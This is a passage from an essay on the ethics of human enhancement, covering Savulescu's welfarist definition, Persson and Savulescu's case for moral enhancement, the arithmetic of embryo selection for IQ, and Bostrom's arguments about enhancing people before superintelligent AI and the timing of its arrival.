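Savulescu, Sandberg and Kahane's welfarist definition of enhancement fits this argument. In *Well-being and enhancement*, they separate functional enhancement, which improves a capacity such as vision or intelligence, from human enhancement, which improves a person's life. They define human enhancement as any state of a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life "in the relevant set of circumstances". *Moral enhancement and the good life* adds that, under this definition, a drug that improves some function without tending to benefit well-being is not an enhancement.

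Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* that losing a capacity can also count as an enhancement. Savulescu describes a woman who blushed so badly in company that she lived as a hermit. Surgeons cut the nerves to her face, removing a normal bodily function, and he reports that this transformed her life.

Sandberg therefore helped to write two different definitions. The one he wrote with Bostrom is more useful for measuring what a drug or a computer does, while the welfarist definition is more useful for deciding whether to take the drug. But the welfarist definition also makes the duty to enhance look more secure than it is. If a change counts as an enhancement only when it is likely to make life better, hardly anyone will deny that there is some reason to make it, so the disagreement is instead about whether a particular drug or gene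 qualifies.

Because Savulescu's definition refers to circumstances, it implies that if AI changes which abilities help people to live well, it also changes what counts as an enhancement. This is an inference from the definition rather than a claim Savulescu makes. A gene that improved memory for facts might be worth having where employers pay for that ability, but worth much less where everyone can consult a reliable machine. Self-discipline might become more valuable if people had to resist letting the machine do all their thinking. Some benefits would be more durable, since a woman with a better memory can still enjoy remembering her own life. Parents who select an embryo have to guess which abilities will help an adult twenty or more years later, and the faster AI advances, the less reliable that guess becomes. This uncertainty weakens the duty to select for narrow abilities more than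 the duty to prevent pain.

### The danger of cleverer people

A change may improve one person's life while endangering everyone else's. In 2008 Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that cognitive enhancement could do this, and they developed the argument in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. Its main premises are these:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to produce an equally great benefit.
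2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or even individuals to harm millions of people.
3. In a huge population, some people are bound to be wicked enough to want to, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.

Moral enhancement means improving people's moral motives or judgement, by biomedical or other methods. Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, and that cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until people find and apply effective moral enhancement.

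The philosopher John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, citing the eradication of smallpox as a counterexample. Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that eradication took a worldwide programme ten years, whereas terrorists who released the virus in major airports could kill as many people much sooner. They add that most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but will probably never have the chance to save as many at once.

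They also argue that killing a person does more harm than saving her does good, because killing is enough to deprive her of her whole future, whereas a rescue is only one of countless things her future depends on. This is less convincing, since by their own definition, benefiting someone means making her better off than she would have been had one not acted. Without rescue, a drowning woman would have no future, so her rescuer gives her as much as a murderer would take. But they do not need this argument. A nuclear war could cause what they call Ultimate Harm, the permanent end of all worthwhile life on Earth, whereas nobody can guarantee that such life will continue forever.

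The claim about a wicked minority rests mostly on arithmetic. If n people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million people and a one-in-a-million probability for each, the chance is about 63%. Halving p reduces it only to 39%, and reducing it to 1% requires making p about a hundred times smaller. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how thorough moral enhancement would have to be. Reducing n works just as well, and governments can do that by restricting access to plutonium or dangerous viruses, without changing anyone's character.

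Persson and Savulescu want biomedical methods because they doubt that education is enough to make people good. A good person must know what is right and also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. Someone may know that racism is false and still react with fear to a foreigner. Persson and Savulescu therefore hope to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they think have a biological basis. This would not require posthumans. Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue in *Normal Human Variation* that enhancement could have a radical impact even within the normal human range. Politics could be very different if most people were as kind as the kindest are now. But *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* admits that finding the techniques may take "quite possibly too much time".

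Harris fears that such treatment would remove the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today, and that those people are no less free just because they cannot bring themselves to be cruel. This is a good answer about how people would act after treatment, but it does not justify treating them against their will. The people most likely to cause a catastrophe are among the least likely to volunteer. Fenton reports in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the 2008 paper endorses compulsory moral enhancement if the technology becomes available.

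That departs strikingly from Savulescu's opposition to coercion. He could appeal to his own exception for preventing harm to others, but the state would have to treat millions of harmless people to reach a few dangerous ones. The treatment might not even count as enhancement under his welfarist definition, because a more altruistic person may give up a good deal of her own well-being. The treatment is no longer justified by its benefit to the person who receives it, but by humanity's need to survive.

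### Whether holding back is safer

Fenton thinks Persson and Savulescu face a dilemma. Moral enhancement needs much more scientific research, which cognitive enhancement could speed up, but the same research would give wicked people better weapons. She also argues that they count the dangers of progress but undervalue its benefits. They compared progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain is not small for people who live with disease, disability or failing crops.

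Her main example is climate change. Cognitively enhanced scientists and economists might find a solution, and she writes that without them humanity will "almost certainly" fail to find one. That claim is too strong, because unenhanced people can also invent cleaner technology and pass laws. But she is right that declining to enhance does not guarantee survival. Persson and Savulescu answered her by giving special weight to even slight risks of major catastrophe. Their reply is inconclusive, because a climate disaster or a natural pandemic could also be a major catastrophe, and cleverer people might prevent it.

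Persson and Savulescu do not call for a halt to cognitive enhancement. In 2008 they wrote that there was a reason not to support it in the foreseeable future, but they left open whether the reasons in its favour were stronger. In their reply to Harris, they say it would hardly be coherent to put cognitive enhancement on hold when it might help scientists find moral enhancement in time, and they ask why people cannot have both. This largely avoids Fenton's dilemma but leaves a difficult problem of timing, since the weapons could arrive before moral enhancement does.

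Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose that regulators first give cognitive enhancement only to scientists working on moral enhancement. Once safe and effective moral enhancement existed, members of the public could receive cognitive enhancement only if they accepted moral enhancement too. The plan makes sense if the drugs are powerful. A drug as weak as modafinil would not speed up the research much, and restricting it would not protect the public from much danger.

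Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, challenge the assumption that cognitive and moral enhancement can be pursued separately. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which includes wisdom as well as knowledge. One of their examples is Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships collapse and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his intellectual life has gone badly. Because they regard wisdom as a moral good too, they conclude that anyone who aims to improve a mind properly must aim at some moral improvement. They also argue that moral flourishing requires certain cognitive capacities.

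Carter and Gordon give a persuasive account of what people should want from cognitive enhancement, but it does little to reduce the danger. A drug might help a terrorist concentrate on making a virus without making him wiser. Carter and Gordon could say that the drug has not promoted his cognitive flourishing, but the virus would be just as deadly. They do not claim that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement, but their argument gives funders a reason to prefer methods that improve judgement over those that only help people absorb information.

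### AI as a danger and as a moral adviser

Persson and Savulescu include AI, along with biological weapons and nanotechnology, among the technologies that may enable many more people to destroy life on Earth this century. Their argument also applies to AI in a way they do not spell out. The danger comes from faster scientific progress, whatever causes it, and AI research tools can speed up science without enhancing anyone's brain. Restricting cognitive drugs would then do little to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, and controls on materials and AI systems would matter more.

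Savulescu has also considered AI as a means of moral improvement. In 2018 he and the philosopher Alberto Giubilini proposed an artificial moral adviser, a program that would help people make moral decisions. They based it on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is impartial, calm and consistent. Unlike that judge, the program would consider the user's principles and values. Giubilini and Savulescu argued that it would correct for human bias while respecting the user's autonomy. In a 2025 paper on psychedelics, virtual reality and AI, Gordon, Savulescu and two colleagues addressed the worry that moral enhancement makes achievement less valuable.

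People can ignore an adviser of this kind, so it avoids the problem of compulsion but is a weak remedy for the danger that Persson and Savulescu describe. It can tell a well-meaning person what her values imply, but they think moral failure often comes from a lack of motivation, which advice may not supply. If it followed a terrorist's values, it might even help him act on them more consistently. Its makers could program it to refuse, but the protection would then come from that restriction, not from any moral improvement in him.

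## Bostrom's Superintelligence on smarter people before smarter machines

Nine years after setting superintelligent machines aside as science fiction, Bostrom made them the subject of *Superintelligence* (2014). The book examines how superintelligence might arise and how people could survive it. Bostrom discusses enhanced humans first as one possible source of superintelligence, and near the end as the people he would most like to have in charge when machines overtake humanity.

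### The biological path

The book considers several routes to superintelligence, including AI, software copies of individual brains, biological enhancement, and implants that link brains to computers. According to *SRG 4*, a summary for an online reading group, Bostrom thinks better nutrition can raise intelligence modestly and expects little from drugs. He expects much more from genetic technology, which might eventually produce a population whose average member is cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

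Bostrom expects machines to surpass even enhanced humans. In a 2014 essay for The Conversation, he wrote that the limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however enhanced. Nerve cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles. A computer can also fill a building, far more space than a brain has inside a skull. And people can copy software in moments, whereas a clever child takes two decades to raise.

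### What choosing an embryo can add

Embryo selection is the simplest of the genetic methods. A couple having fertility treatment produce several embryos, and a laboratory reads the DNA of each and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman estimated the possible gains in a 2014 paper, and *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces their main results.

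Suppose the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Compared with a random choice, implanting the highest-scoring of n embryos adds on average

gain = σ × e(n),

where e(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that σ was 7.5 IQ points, which gives gains of about 4, 11.5 and 24 points. Returns diminish quickly, since going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain.

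The assumed spread matters just as much. Siblings may well differ by more than 7.5 points, but parents can select only on the differences that a score detects. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and one couple's embryos have about half the population's genetic variance. If a score explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, the spread is σ = 15 × √(R²/2). A spread of 7.5 points therefore requires a score that explains half the variation in IQ.

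Real scores explain far less. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts an existing score at 4.9%, and uses a large study of siblings to set a ceiling of 14% for scores of this kind. Even at the ceiling, choosing from ten embryos would add about six points. When one person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two results differ by eight points on average. The formula gives these expected gains in IQ points:

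| Embryos | Score explains 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's spread) | Score explains 14% (ceiling from siblings) | Score explains 4.9% (existing score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Researchers disagree about the ceiling. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it at 33% or more, which would allow a gain of nine IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. That figure comes from comparing unrelated people, whose genetic differences overlap with differences in family background, so the sibling figure is a better guide to choosing between one couple's embryos. Poor IQ tests can lower such estimates, though, so the true ceiling may be somewhat higher.

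### Repeated selection and brain implants

Iterated embryo selection would get around the diminishing returns by breeding from the winners. Shulman described it in its current form in 2009, according to the reference entry *iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would follow four steps:

1. Test a batch of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Extract stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which would take six months or less.
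3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat the cycle until large genetic changes have built up.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten would add 11.5 IQ points in the first round. If every round added as much, five rounds would add more than 50 points in under three years. But later rounds would add less as the embryos became more alike, and a weak genetic score would reduce the gain from every round. Nobody knows how people with such unusual combinations of genes would turn out. Bostrom and Ord also admit that their Reversal Test is less conclusive for very large changes such as this one.

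Shulman and Bostrom also point out that, to avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use much of its selective power to remove harmful variants. Either way, the children would probably be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which might put many people off.

Bostrom doubts that brain-computer interfaces will produce superintelligence. *SRG 4* lists his reasons, beginning with the substantial health risks. People's existing ways of taking in and giving out information are also hard to improve on. Faster input would do little good if the main limit were the brain's capacity to make sense of it. He also doesn't expect people to download knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

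### Why enhance people first?

In the 2014 essay, Bostrom says enhancement would not enable anyone "to keep up with the machines". In his view it would hasten the day when machines overtake people, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He nevertheless calls enhancement perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He thinks it would be better on balance if "a more competent breed of human" engineered and oversaw the transition, even if the transition then came somewhat earlier.

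Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* explains why an earlier transition could still be safer. In a passage quoted in a 2020 summary of the book, Bostrom says that enhancement would speed up progress on machine intelligence, many other technologies and the control problem, which is the problem of ensuring that superintelligent machines are safe and beneficial.

Bostrom separates state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous situation, so leaving that situation sooner reduces it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as launching the first superintelligence, and depends on how well people have prepared. *Superintelligence 27*, another post from the reading group, reports that he considers the state risks of waiting low relative to the step risk from AI. His case for enhancement therefore depends mainly on how much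 it helps people prepare.

Preparation is better measured by the work people have done on control than by the years that have passed. Suppose that superintelligence is T years away at the present pace, and that an enhanced generation starts work after D years. From then on, AI research goes a times as fast and control research c times as fast. Machines arrive after D + (T − D)/a years. By then, people have done as much control work as would take

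D + (T − D) × c/a

years at the present pace. With T = 50, D = 20, a = 1.5 and c = 2, superintelligence arrives after 40 years instead of 50, but people have done 60 years' worth of control work. If c is only 1.2, they have done 44 years' worth and are less prepared than if nobody had been enhanced. The notation is not Bostrom's, but it shows that his argument needs both c > a and T > D.

The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* connects this to chapter 14's general principle of slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating those that reduce existential risk. Enhancement is hard to classify because it can both lead to superintelligence and help people control it.

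The map also gives a separate argument for starting AI research early. Society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts with more primitive technology will take longer to succeed, leaving more time to prepare. This argument does not support hiring cleverer researchers, because they would shorten that time.

### Would cleverer people make AI safer?

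The weakest premise is that enhancement would help research on controlling AI more than it helped AI research, so that c exceeds a, but there are some reasons to believe it. Engineers can improve an AI system by trial and error, but nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Control research therefore depends more on foresight and theory, where high intelligence should be especially useful. AI research also depends on computing hardware, and smarter programmers cannot fully make up for a shortage of it.

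But c and a also depend on where enhanced people choose to work. Companies and governments that expect to profit from powerful AI will pay them to build it. The 2020 summary reports Bostrom's view that a race to superintelligence would reduce investment in safety. A cleverer workforce would not remove the pressure to race. One reader of *SRG 4* objected that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas, which is close to Persson and Savulescu's worry about cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement. The executives or officials who decide when to launch a system may not be enhanced.

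Enhanced people could plausibly do what the premise claims, but it is much less plausible that a competitive industry would have them do it. The premise becomes more credible if governments or companies reserve enough money and authority for safety work. Bostrom's essay proposes institutional innovations alongside genetic engineering to improve "our collective intelligence and wisdom", and the institutions may matter more to the argument than the genetic engineering.

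### The timetable in late 2026

The other condition, T > D, looked reasonable in 2014. Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. A child born from an embryo selected in 2014 would be about 35 by then. A child born from an embryo selected today could hardly begin research before the late 2040s.

Parents in the United States can already buy embryo scores for intelligence, although Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection. The companies selling these scores give the highest estimates of the IQ gain. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight expects six extra IQ points from choosing among five embryos. By the formula above, its score would have to explain about 24% of the variation in IQ. Another company, Nucleus Genomics, projects a difference of 14.3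 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the expected gain over a random choice is about half that.

Independent researchers expect smaller gains. Polyakov (2026), in *Want a tall, smart child?*, reports modelling that suggests a benefit of "perhaps a few IQ points" and calls the predictions extremely uncertain. The scores are based on data from people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up in a very different environment. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, adds that most of the underlying studies used European populations, so the predictions are less reliable for everyone else. He cites the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which said in December 2025 that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or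 clinical value of polygenic embryo screening.

Many couples also have too few embryos. Porneso considers five the minimum for useful ranking and thinks the method is better suited to people who can produce ten or more. The best embryo may then fail to implant, or the pregnancy may miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that the best polygenic score available in 2016 could add about three IQ points with ten embryos, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points after accounting for egg numbers and losses in two groups of patients. Scores have since improved, but couples still lose embryos.

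A small average gain could matter if nearly everyone had it. Raising a whole population's IQ by six points, without changing the spread, would more than triple the share of people above 145. But few parents will go through fertility treatment for six points, and according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, selection is unlikely ever to reach more than about 10% of the American population.

Iterated selection could in theory do far more, but it remains a proposal. The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which laboratories would have to do reliably over several generations. Even if scientists solved this problem tomorrow, the benefits would not come until the children grew up.

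Brain implants would avoid that delay because surgeons could fit them in adults. Current uses are medical, though, such as helping paralysed people control prosthetic limbs. These uses greatly benefit patients, but they are not evidence that an implant would make a healthy scientist better at research.

AI has meanwhile advanced much faster. Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of Bostrom's July interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, reports that developers release new models every few weeks and that these increasingly automate coding. Bostrom now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years. If it does, selecting embryos today will contribute nothing to the transition. The same holds under many slower forecasts, since a child selected now would be only about 18 in 2045.

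The 2014 argument therefore needs a form of enhancement that works on adults. Today's drugs are too weak. AI assistants, which Bostrom and Sandberg's definition would include, are more powerful, but they speed up AI research as well as work on control. As with genetic enhancement, it is important whether they speed up work on control more than AI research.

### Bostrom's present view

Bostrom now expects AI to deliver enhancement. According to Shortform, he told Rogan that superintelligence would rapidly advance life extension, cognitive enhancement and perhaps the uploading of minds. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he imagines a world in which technology has solved humanity's practical problems, and asks what people would then live for. People there can alter their minds and bodies at will, but no longer need to do so to prepare for machines.

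This reverses the order of events in the 2014 essay but does not retract Bostrom's argument there that it would be better for enhancement to come first. He can still believe that while expecting it to come second.

Bostrom's priorities are also different in his latest work, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares the risks of AI with the deaths that will occur without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives safely and medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they have about 1,400 years left. Launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone immediately would therefore increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or if x is below about 97%.

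That result depends on counting only the interests of people who already exist and on comparing an immediate launch with never launching. Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people continue to die. Here the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. Under many assumptions he recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

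Bostrom emphasises in his post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would have to include other factors. He told Gulan Media in February 2026 that prioritising people alive today plausibly favours shorter timelines, while valuing future generations equally might favour a more patient approach. In 2014 he treated an earlier transition as a drawback that better oversight would justify. If only existing people count, an earlier transition is itself a benefit, provided the risk is not too great.

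Bostrom thanks Sandberg for comments on the 2026 paper, though this does not show that Sandberg agrees with its conclusions.

A pause of a few years would be too short to raise a generation of enhanced researchers, but a much longer one would leave enough time. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for an indefinite global ban on advanced AI and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help humanity through the eventual transition. Their plan would enhance people before building smarter machines, as Bostrom preferred in 2014, but governments would have to enforce the ban for decades while the children grew up.
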